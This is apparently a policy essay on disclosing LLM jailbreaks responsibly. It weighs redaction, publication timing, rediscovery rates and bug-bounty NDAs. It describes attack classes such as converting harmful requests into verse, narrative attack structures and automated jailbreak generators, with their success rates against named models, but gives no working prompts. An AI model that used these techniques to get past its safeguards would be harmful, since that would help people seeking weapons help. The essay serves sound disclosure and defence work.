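The second reason is weaker because UK AISI offers no direct evidence of what attackers are doing. But the decision doesn't depend much on it, because a general description adds little for groups that can find the method themselves, and other groups would have trouble building the attack from it.

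UK AISI also tested its redactions, which few researchers seem to do. It watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and concluded that they would need to do substantial further research. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help.

That last result concerns one person, so it gives only a rough idea of the difficulty. Someone without help would presumably take longer. Several weeks of expert work would stop an amateur, but not a well-funded group that badly wanted the attack.

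CNAS argues that the method began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. It cites a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that took six hours and one of Fable 5 that took a few hours more or less. UK AISI found both, so they may show how good its team has become, but they are poor evidence that publishing the idea helped anyone else.

### When the title gives away the attack

In November 2025, a team at Icaro Lab in Rome also withheld its attack strings, but the redaction protected far less. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 25 models from nine developers. The team's 20 handmade prompts succeeded 62% of the time on average. When the team had a model convert 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, their success rate rose from 8% to 43%.

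The researchers printed a harmless example instead of the real prompts, but they published the type of technique, a general description of the automatic conversion, and success rates for each model and each kind of risk. They don't say in the paper whether they warned the developers first. According to WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the team said it had contacted Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to share its results.

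The team told WIRED that the prompts were too dangerous to share and that writing them was "probably easier than one might think". Team member Federico Pierucci said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that no specialist had written the prompts and that the team's literary ability was limited.

If that is right, an attacker needs little beyond the title. UK AISI and Icaro Lab both withheld their attack strings, but an attacker starting from UK AISI's public description has weeks of work ahead, while one starting from Icaro Lab's may need only an afternoon. The withheld prompts had some value, since the handmade ones worked better than the automatic ones, though the two sets contained different requests.

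Icaro Lab could have delayed naming the technique until developers had tested defences against it, or described it more broadly as a change of style that safeguards handle badly. Either choice would have made the paper less interesting, and a vague description would have left smaller developers unsure what to test. A delay seems better for an attack this easy to rebuild, because developers the team hadn't contacted would eventually learn exactly what to fix.

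### The complaint that nobody can check

Withholding the prompts also drew criticism. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, writes that it "raises tensions between security and verifiability" and makes peer review harder. He adds that outsiders have little to audit because one AI model wrote most of the prompts and other models did most of the judging.

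His complaint is partly wrong, because the paper has tables of the detailed results by model and by category of risk that he says are missing. Without those tables, nobody outside the team could have noticed that some of the paper's summary claims are inaccurate. Success rates for Anthropic's models are 45% to 55% in the text but 10%, 35% and 45% in the table. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell from 2.27% to 0.60% on the converted requests, contrary to the claim in the text that every model type became more vulnerable.

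The rest of his complaint is fair. Bisconti and colleagues report in one place that people checked 5% of all outputs, and in another that people labelled 600 of about 60,000, which is 1%. Readers can't resolve this discrepancy or tell how many of the answers marked unsafe were really dangerous. The overall finding probably holds, because a few bad labels couldn't explain the difference between 8% and 43%, but the exact rates are less trustworthy.

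Queiroz also wants to know which features of the prompts make them effective. This is a normal scientific request, and the answer would help developers understand the weakness, but it would also help an attacker decide what to keep and what to drop. Giving Queiroz the prompts privately would let him check the results, whereas publishing an analysis of the features would give everyone part of what they need to write similar prompts.

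### How redactions fail

The most basic mistake is to remove the wrong part. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper from Icaro Lab, reported that another technique succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models. The paper printed the structure of the attack with the harmful content removed, explaining that this would illustrate it "without enabling direct reproduction". But an attacker already knows what harmful thing to ask for and lacks only the structure that gets the model to answer, which the paper supplied. Barton-Cooper, by contrast, withheld the structure of his template.

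Another mistake is to withhold the attacks but release the program that writes them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) includes the complete source code for an automated attack and step-by-step instructions for running it. It leaves out the database of successful attack templates on the grounds that they are highly effective against large models. Someone with the code and enough computing power could probably produce a similar database. The omission adds some cost and delay for an attacker, but far less than UK AISI's decision to withhold the code.

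In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) also withheld his prompts, but he released a large model he had trained to write attacks and reported which general approach had worked on which named model. He didn't notify the developers because all the approaches were already well known.

His choices probably did little harm, since his targets included a phishing email and a fake academic abstract, and only four of his 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Releasing the same kinds of details would be reckless for a jailbreak that reliably helped with a pathogen. "We withheld the prompts" describes both his release and UK AISI's, so the phrase is of almost no use for judging whether a redaction is adequate.

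Ablation tables can reveal exploit details in a way that is easy to overlook. An ablation removes one component of an attack at a time and measures how much the success rate falls. Machine learning reviewers often expect one. If the table names the components, it shows attackers which ones to include and how much each matters. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), a later study of the poetry attack, prints an example prompt and compares it with versions that lack some of its features. It would be safer to label the components with letters and share the key only with developers and vetted researchers. Readers could still see whether the attack depends on one component or several.

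Each of these disclosures might look harmless alone, so a researcher should test the public package as a whole, including the title, figures, code and any accompanying talk or interview. The researcher can easily copy UK AISI's method on a small scale by asking a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the attack to rebuild it from the package, using a model whose developer has agreed to the test, and recording how long it takes. If the colleague succeeds in a day, the redaction has failed, regardless of how much text it removed.

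### How finely to report results

A list of vulnerable models can help an attacker choose which model to target, though it can't help anyone rebuild the attack. It helps most when the requests concern weapons, because each failed attempt might get the attacker's account flagged or closed. A table showing which model answers which kind of weapons question would spare the attacker those attempts.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, limits this risk by controlling how finely it breaks down its results. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible, because published results "cannot be recalled". They divided the benchmark into three groups:

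| Published for each model | Published only as an average across models | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, and how much worse the model did under attack | Results for each kind of harm | Each model's results for each kind of harm |
| | Results for each category of attack | Exact prompts, attack code and the identity of the specific attacks |
| | | The models, prompts and thresholds that make up the automated grader |

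They publish the grader's rules and measured error rates but withhold its settings, because a developer could use the settings to raise a model's score without making the model safer. They reserve the full records for authorized auditors and researchers. A member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

For indiscriminate weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish results more detailed than averages across models. They plan to publish more detail on child sexual exploitation, even though such material has no lawful use. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to this abuse. They therefore had to consider both how severe the harm was and whether anyone outside the developer could do something useful with the result.

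They required any release of results this sensitive to include margins of error. Version 1.0 of the benchmark couldn't meet that requirement because it used only 24 starting prompts for each kind of harm and its automated grader still made too many mistakes. So they withheld the detailed results for individual models in every category. Requiring margins of error is a good rule for smaller studies too, because a wrong entry can send customers to a dangerous model or harm a developer that did nothing wrong.

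When a report gives only averages, a hospital or government department choosing a model can't tell which one gives the most help with weapons, and the developer of that model escapes public criticism. Barton-Cooper accepted more risk and published results by model and type of weapon.

Both choices are defensible, partly because the models differed. All eight in the MLCommons benchmark were open-weight, so public pressure couldn't fix copies people had already downloaded. Many of the models in Barton-Cooper's work ran on their developers' servers, where pressure can still get the developer to fix the model for every user. A researcher should be more willing to name a hosted model than an open-weight one that will stay vulnerable whatever its developer does. This is especially true if the hosted model's developer has had time to act and hasn't.

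## Weigh withholding against publishing

The attack string, working details and automation code should stay restricted while a capable model is still vulnerable, but that could mean months or decades. Arguments for withholding them longer draw on fields such as biology and nuclear engineering, where secrecy is normal, while those for publishing come mostly from software.

### The case for withholding

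Some true information is dangerous to spread. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts such dangers into types, several of which fit parts of a jailbreak finding:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Elicited output can be one, and so can an attack string.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. Naming the poetry attack creates one, because the idea is most of the attack.
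- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent, even if it is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the ones that work, so singling one out saves effort.

Attention hazards matter for an attack like Barton-Cooper's, which combined well-known techniques.

None of this proves that withholding is right. Bostrom deliberately lists harms without weighing them against benefits, and merely announcing that a model is vulnerable creates an attention hazard. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher can reduce this risk by routinely withholding attack strings and saying so in one plain sentence, rather than telling journalists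 how dangerous the strings are.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) weigh the harms of publication against its benefits. They argue that publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. It helps defenders only if an effective fix exists and can spread easily.

Software does well by this standard. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, updates install automatically, and attackers had a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway. Physical locks do worse. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Nuclear engineering does worse still, since a centrifuge blueprint helps someone enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone protect against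 a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had recently impersonated a chief executive on the telephone with a synthetic voice. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that nobody can patch.

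This reason doesn't apply well to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research such as text generators, but a jailbreak of a hosted model is a technical weakness that one company can address for all its users. Under their framework, a central fix like this favours disclosure. Their comparison with biology applies better, because a jailbreak won't help anyone make a vaccine.

Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have each researcher disregard this and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That seems right, because otherwise every team could use the others as an excuse. The chance that attackers will find the attack by themselves should still count, because no norm among researchers will stop them.

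### The case for publishing

Publishing an attack lets people the researcher doesn't know work on defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, gave this reason for releasing his team's text generator in full, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. A University of Washington team made a similar argument for Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that others could study the threat.

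Grover also shows how a release can help both defenders and attackers. When the team used its detector to filter out easily caught articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Similarly, a small developer could use a published jailbreak to train a classifier, and an attacker could use it as a starting point for variants that get past that classifier.

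The best reply to the case for publishing is that a researcher can share the attack privately with developers and vetted defenders. This preserves much of the benefit, but it loses the contributions of students and small firms who would never have applied for access. That loss is very hard to measure, because nobody can count the defences they would have built.

Publication also lets other researchers replicate the work. Queiroz's complaint about the poetry study was reasonable on this point. Private access for reviewers only partly addresses it, since the researcher or developer may choose the reviewers.

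Sometimes people can replicate a system without the withheld material. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the whole population of wrongdoers matters, not only the most capable. The students showed that withholding doesn't stop skilled people, but it could still have stopped many less skilled ones.

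The remaining practical argument for publishing is that it puts pressure on developers. A researcher who withholds the details can still embarrass the developer by naming it and reporting how often the exploit worked on its model, but this doesn't create the threat of attack that publishing the details would. The software evidence doesn't show which threat matters more. A researcher who wants to keep both should wait until the fix has passed its tests before promising to withhold the details permanently.

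### The objection to security through secrecy

Security engineers use "security through obscurity" to criticize protecting a system by hiding how it works, instead of making it strong enough to withstand attackers who know. Secrets tend to get out, and the system's owner may not notice. An owner who feels safe may also put off repairs.

It makes sense for armies to keep the locations of their minefields secret, even though publishing software code is useful. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe summarise, explains the difference by how much the defender can learn from outsiders. Flaws in software are hard to hide, and outsiders prompt programmers to fix them, but an army has little to learn from outsiders about its own mines.

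Publishing the class of technique is usually better than withholding it, because many developers may share the weakness and outsiders may think of better defences. The case for withholding the exact attack string is stronger once every affected developer has it, since publishing it would teach them little more.

The objection that withholding exploit details is security through obscurity is most convincing when secrecy replaces a fix, as when a developer persuades a researcher to keep quiet and then leaves the model unchanged. But if the developer has already done what it can to fix the problem, withholding them adds protection. If the details later leak, attackers get what full publication would have given them years earlier, though defenders have lost time they could have used to prepare.

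Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are a harder case, because secrecy may be the only protection left and it is weak. But publishing the attack string wouldn't make those copies safer. The public needs a warning that the model is vulnerable, so that governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials and developers can think more carefully before releasing the next model.

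### A simple model of when to publish

A small model can show which assumptions drive the decision. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured its inputs for a real jailbreak.

Let H be the yearly harm that publishing the details today would add, and D the yearly benefit to defenders, in the same units. If attackers rediscover the attack at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that they still haven't found it after t years is e^(−λt), so the harm that publishing would add falls to H·e^(−λt). Defenders also learn on their own, at a rate δ per year, so the benefit falls to D·e^(−δt).

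Withholding pays while

H·e^(−λt) > D·e^(−δt).

Dividing both sides by D·e^(−λt) gives H/D > e^((λ−δ)t), and taking logarithms gives ln(H/D) > (λ − δ)t. If H is greater than D and λ is greater than δ, this holds until

t* = ln(H/D) / (λ − δ),

which is the best time to publish. If H is greater than D but attackers learn no faster than defenders, the harm stays above the benefit forever and the researcher should never publish.

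When H is less than D, publishing looks worthwhile today, but it can't be undone, so the researcher also has to consider later years. If λ is at least as large as δ, the benefit always exceeds the harm, and the researcher should publish now. If λ is smaller than δ, the harm eventually exceeds the benefit, so the researcher has to compare the totals. Over all future years, publishing now adds H/λ of harm and D/δ of benefit. The researcher should publish now if D/δ is larger and never publish if H/λ is larger.

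Suppose publication would do twice as much good as harm this year, with δ = 1 and λ = 0.2. The harm overtakes the benefit after about ten months. If H is 1, the total benefit is 2 and the total harm is 5, so the researcher should withhold the details despite the favourable first year.

The table shows t* when publication would initially do ten times as much harm as good (H/D = 10).

| Rediscovery rate λ | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' learning rate δ | When to publish |
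|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 0.2 | After about 7 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.2 | After about 2.9 years |
| 0.059 | 17 years | 0.02 | After about 59 years |

The wait depends much less on H/D than on the two rates. Raising H/D from 10 to 100 only doubles it. But if defenders in the bottom row learned at 0.2, as in the other rows, they would learn faster than attackers, and the answer would change from 59 years to never. People who disagree about publishing a jailbreak should therefore spend less time on exactly how bad it is and more on how soon others will find it.

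### How often people rediscover software flaws

The figure of 0.059 comes from research on software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the maker hasn't yet patched. The exploits covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

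About 40% of the flaws had become public over the 14 years. To estimate a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stockpile every 365 days and discards any flaw that has become public. In the median year, the owner would discard 5.76% of the stockpile. With checks every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per check.

They also estimated how long the exploits lasted, using the 127 with suitable records. Because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, they fitted a curve that assumed a constant risk of discovery, which gave an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84). A quarter of the exploits lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

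In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates using a different method. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had at least two independent reporters. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was lowest for OpenSSL (3.5%) and highest for Android (21.9%), with Chrome at 10.8%.

These figures correct those in the July version of Herr and colleagues' paper, which relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Google's own testing software had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. In October, Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. They also dropped a thought experiment about the National Security Agency, which they had used in July to suggest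 that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

Their method probably still misses many rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and criminals who find it don't report it. Even records kept in good faith have gaps. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two teams that found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other.

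The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart counted how often a private group's flaws became public, while Herr and colleagues counted how often two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. People who report flaws often use similar automated tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. A private group may look for unusual flaws by hand.

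The estimated chance of discovery also depends on the statistic used. If risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies λ of about 0.145, or a 13.5% chance of discovery each year. That is more than double Ablon and Bogart's median of 5.76% and falls between Herr and colleagues' rates for Chrome and Android. A median doesn't show how high the rate was in the worst years. The sample of 127 exploits also excluded flaws in abandoned products, which may never get a patch.

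Practitioners also disagree about how long zero-days last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a zero-day supplier, put their average shelf life at closer to one year. Another RAND report estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, partly because it is uncertain how long vulnerabilities last.

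The next table puts these software figures into the model, with H/D = 10 and δ = 0.02.

| Source of the rate | λ | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly loss | 0.059 | After about 59 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 0.114 | After about 24 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life | 0.145 | After about 18 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.247 | After about 10 years |
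| Brown's estimate in Motherboard | 1 | After about 2.3 years |

The table's figures depend too much on its inputs to set a publication date. Ablon and Bogart's data alone support either 18 years or 59. If δ were 0.2, the top three rows would become "never" and Android's wait would rise to about 49 years.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues saw within a year came in the first month. Patches may have ended the reporting, or people may rediscover the easy flaws quickly and miss the hard ones for years. If jailbreaks follow the second pattern, one that nobody else has found after a year is likely to stay secret for longer than the average suggests.

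Both papers address whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying. In that situation the product's maker doesn't know about the flaw, so a second discoverer can attack everyone who uses the product. A researcher who has reported a jailbreak and seen it fixed creates much less danger by staying silent. The papers' rates are therefore more useful here than their arguments about disclosure.

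### What the jailbreak cases suggest about λ

The results from Barton-Cooper, FAR.AI and UK AISI don't give a yearly rate, but they suggest it varies widely. Someone else independently found a prompt similar to Barton-Cooper's, whereas people had fully broken one of Anthropic's defences only once before UK AISI automated the search.

For jailbreaks, λ should also include the discovery of any substitute that works as well as the original. This makes λ higher for a poorly defended model, which may have thousands of substitutes, than for a well-defended one, which may have very few. A researcher could estimate λ by asking several people of different abilities to look for an equally good attack without hints, and recording how long each takes.

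Uncertainty about λ favours withholding. Suppose a researcher thinks λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.059, with δ = 0.2 and H/D = 10. If λ were known to be 1, the model would favour publishing after 2.9 years. With both values possible, it never favours publishing, because the average of the two harm curves always stays above the benefit. Most of the later harm comes from the λ = 0.059 case. Evidence that attackers already have the attack would change this result, so it is worth looking for.

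### What the model leaves out

Because H is an average, a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that causes a loss of 10,000 units counts the same as a certain loss of 10 units each year. Many people would accept the certain loss to avoid the risk of disaster, and a researcher who agrees should use a higher H for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The higher H is justified only if the model's help could plausibly lead to the disaster, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything.

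**Leaks.** Someone may steal the withheld details or pass them on, so withholding is worth less if the researcher can't store them safely. A yearly leak chance of about 5% has roughly the same effect as adding 0.05 to λ. In the 59-year example, the best time to publish falls to about 26 years.

The model treats attackers as one group, so a single rediscovery removes all the harm that publication could add. But an intelligence agency that finds a jailbreak will probably keep it secret, and publication would still give it to everyone in the Goldilocks zone. The software studies count a flaw as rediscovered when one other party reports or publishes it, so using their rates for λ could make publication look safe too early. The studies also miss attackers who find a flaw and don't disclose it, which has the opposite effect. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics' main concern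 isn't quite how often zero-days become public.

In the model, only rediscovery reduces the harm of publication, but published software exploits also lose value as people patch. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's cybersecurity agencies that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. The model therefore overstates the harm when a developer can respond to publication by strengthening a hosted AI model, but not when the vulnerable AI model is a downloaded copy.

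If vetted defenders already have the details through private sharing, D includes only the benefit to everyone else. Sharing that provided 90% of the defensive benefit would raise H/D from 10 to 100. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.2, this would move the best time to publish from 2.9 years to about 5.8. Good private access therefore strengthens the case for withholding, but a scheme that turns most defenders away barely reduces D.

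## Agree terms with the developer

Developers often want a researcher to promise lasting silence about a jailbreak, and some will pay for it. A researcher should settle what the developer owes in return before making that promise, because afterwards the developer has little reason to negotiate.

### What a promise of silence gives up

Software makers take the threat of publication seriously because teams such as Project Zero carry it out. Researchers would find it hard to make the same threat with a weapons jailbreak, because publishing a working attack to punish a slow developer would mainly endanger the public, and the developer knows that a responsible researcher probably won't do it. Threatening to publish a short summary is milder but much more credible.

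The milder threat may work better, as some invented numbers show. Suppose publishing the attack string would cost the developer $10 million, but the developer sees only a 1% chance that the researcher will publish it. The expected cost is $100,000. If publishing a summary would cost the developer $1 million and the developer sees a 50% chance of that happening, the expected cost is $500,000.

If this is roughly right, a researcher loses little leverage by promising never to publish the attack string. They lose much more by promising never to mention the finding, because the developer can then delay a fix without anyone noticing. The NDAs for biological jailbreaks tend to require both promises.

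*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) gives a recent example of private reports going unanswered. Alt Security, a cybersecurity company, found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems through a standard Anthropic introduced. It said that the five flaws it had publicly identified had fixes, but that many it had reported privately were still waiting for one. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or Alt Security may have waited for them before going public. These were ordinary software flaws, so the example only suggests what might happen with jailbreak reports.

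### Terms that can replace the threat

The terms below would restore most of the lost pressure without putting the attack string in public.

| Term | What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to fix | One date for a first mitigation and a later one for passing a test on close variants | The developer blocks one wording, or keeps promising a fix |
| Right to say the finding exists | Permission to name the developer, the model and the date of the report soon after reporting | Nobody outside knows that there is anything to fix |
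| Public summary | A dated right to publish an agreed list of parts; the developer may correct errors but not refuse | "Coordinating" publication becomes a veto |
| Permission to tell others | Freedom to give the full attack to governments and other affected developers from the first day | The attack keeps working elsewhere |
| Severity appeal | A fresh grade from an expert whom both sides accept | The developer grades its own failure |
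| Release from silence | Freedom to publish the summary early if the developer misses a deadline or rejects the report | The silence continues although nobody is working on a fix |

The deadlines Anthropic gives other companies are a useful precedent. When its models find flaws in another company's software, Anthropic has generally given the maker the industry-standard 90 days, under its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

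According to Anthropic, the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely, but "neither assumption holds today". Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's new deadlines don't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to it, but a researcher can fairly ask it to accept terms similar to those it sets for others.

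A proper fix for a jailbreak may take longer than that, but a first mitigation can be quick, so the table has a date for each. In June 2026, under pressure from the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in less than three weeks.

The severity appeal matters because even well-connected researchers lose arguments about severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but dispute how serious its findings are. The developers also set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. The expert who hears an appeal should grade the attack as if it were already public, so that the researcher's silence doesn't lower the grade.

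If the developer misses its deadline, the terms should let the researcher say so and publish the summary. They should also let the researcher publish the summary if the developer rejects the report as too minor to reward, since the developer would then have little reason to forbid a general description of the finding. The terms should never allow the researcher to publish the attack string, the automation code or the elicited output.

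### What the programmes offered in late 2026

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both run one for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and both require a non-disclosure agreement.

Under the March terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever they submit indefinitely. A participant could therefore still need permission to discuss their own jailbreak after Anthropic has published it.

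OpenAI's restrictions have been at least as broad. When OpenAI (2025) invited applications that July, its NDA covered all prompts, completions (the model's replies), findings and communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), from April, uses the same wording and makes no exception for jailbreaks that OpenAI has fixed. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions.

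On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. It ended testing of GPT-5.5 later that month, which left GPT-5.6 as the target. Participants still sign an NDA, but OpenAI didn't describe its terms in the announcement, so applicants should check whether the wording has changed.

Both programmes require confidentiality but don't guarantee payment. Anthropic decides what deserves a reward at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric. Under OpenAI's April terms, someone who found a second universal jailbreak a day after the winner could have been bound by an NDA and received no money, because smaller awards were discretionary.

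The prizes also look small compared with what OpenAI pays for software flaws. It now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a critical flaw in its products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times the biological prize.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, launched in July 2026, is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it pays nothing but that anyone can submit without an NDA. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic runs the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties.

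Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of pressure from the US government, not because of the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since the programme followed directly from the Fable 5 dispute. But there is also a respectable reason to treat cyber and weapons jailbreaks differently. Anthropic argues that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and the same is rarely true of weapons details. This could justify a stricter rule for publishing a weapons jailbreak's attack string and outputs, but not a ban on saying that the jailbreak existed.

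Other developers offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have. Google prefers users to report bad answers inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both ways of doing this, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content, and found that neither lets a researcher describe the method behind a jailbreak.

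| Route | Payment | NDA | May the researcher publish? | May the researcher tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic biological bounty | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
| OpenAI biological bounty | $50,000 | Yes | No, if the April wording still applies | No exception in the April wording |
| Anthropic cyber programme for Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
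| Anthropic public form for biological jailbreaks | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | None for jailbreaks | None, because there is no programme | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty. SecurityBrief US reports that it excludes jailbreaks without a clear effect on safety or abuse, such as those that only make a model use rude language. Weapons jailbreaks clearly affect safety, but a researcher should ask OpenAI whether this bounty accepts them before sending any details.

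### Reporting without joining a bounty

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (March 2026) links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and doesn't mention an NDA. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they claim that a researcher who is outside the bounties, or won't accept permanent silence, has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to developers.

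Anthropic also gives email addresses for jailbreak reports in two policies that otherwise cover software flaws, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and the May 2026 policy for its software bug bounty. Someone with a chemical or nuclear jailbreak, which the form doesn't cover, could use either address.

Anthropic has a form for reporting jailbreaks, but it is fair to doubt that this channel is safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days. On the jailbreak form's page, it doesn't promise a reply, a date for a fix or protection from legal action. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI drew only an automated response, which shows that a reporting address is of little use without such promises.

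A researcher can also send the finding to CERT/CC, which has handled jailbreaks before. CERT/CC normally publishes findings, so the researcher should first ask in writing whether it will keep the attack string private indefinitely.

### Legal risk

Trying to get dangerous answers from a model usually breaks its developer's usage policy, even if the researcher means well. The developer might close the researcher's account or, in the worst case, sue. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

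Anthropic's safe harbour applies to software flaws. The same policy excludes adversarial testing of models, though it also invites people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone for sending a report it asked for, but a nervous researcher would want a written promise not to sue.

The safe harbour also limits how a researcher can bargain. Anthropic says in its software bounty policy that reports "must be unconditional and may not involve extortion or threats". A researcher who offers to explain a jailbreak only if the developer first accepts a deadline could lose protection, and the company's lawyers might see the offer as blackmail.

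Reporting the whole finding without conditions and negotiating confidentiality separately is safer. Anthropic asks people who report software flaws to include any plans for publication, so a researcher can put a schedule in the report without making it a condition. The developer can then start its repair, and the researcher keeps some bargaining power because nobody is obliged to sign an NDA after reporting.

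Even Anthropic's relatively friendly software policies set no deadline for allowing researchers to publish. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The Fable 5 programme also requires researchers to coordinate the timing, so they should ask what happens if Anthropic never agrees to a date.

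Other researchers had proposed stronger protection more than a year earlier. In 2025, Longpre and Appel summarised a paper by 34 authors from AI, law, security and policy. The paper includes legal language for a safe harbour that developers could adopt. A developer would promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that they had broken its testing rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) also calls for protection from punitive account bans. This matters for jailbreaks because a researcher whose account is closed can't check whether the fix works.

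### Why developers want broad NDAs

Anthropic says its NDA exists "to protect Program confidentiality". Participants in its biological bounty receive the harmful test questions and free access to a copy of the model with its current classifiers, and they may also learn how the safeguards work. Leaking any of this would help attackers, and leaking the questions would also make the test less useful.

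Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs also prevent serious harm by stopping people from publishing a jailbreak before the developer can fix it. Even the ban on disclosing resolved jailbreaks is partly justified, since a fix on one model may not end the danger.

These reasons don't explain why a participant can't say, months after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed, or why Anthropic requires consent before the participant warns another affected developer.

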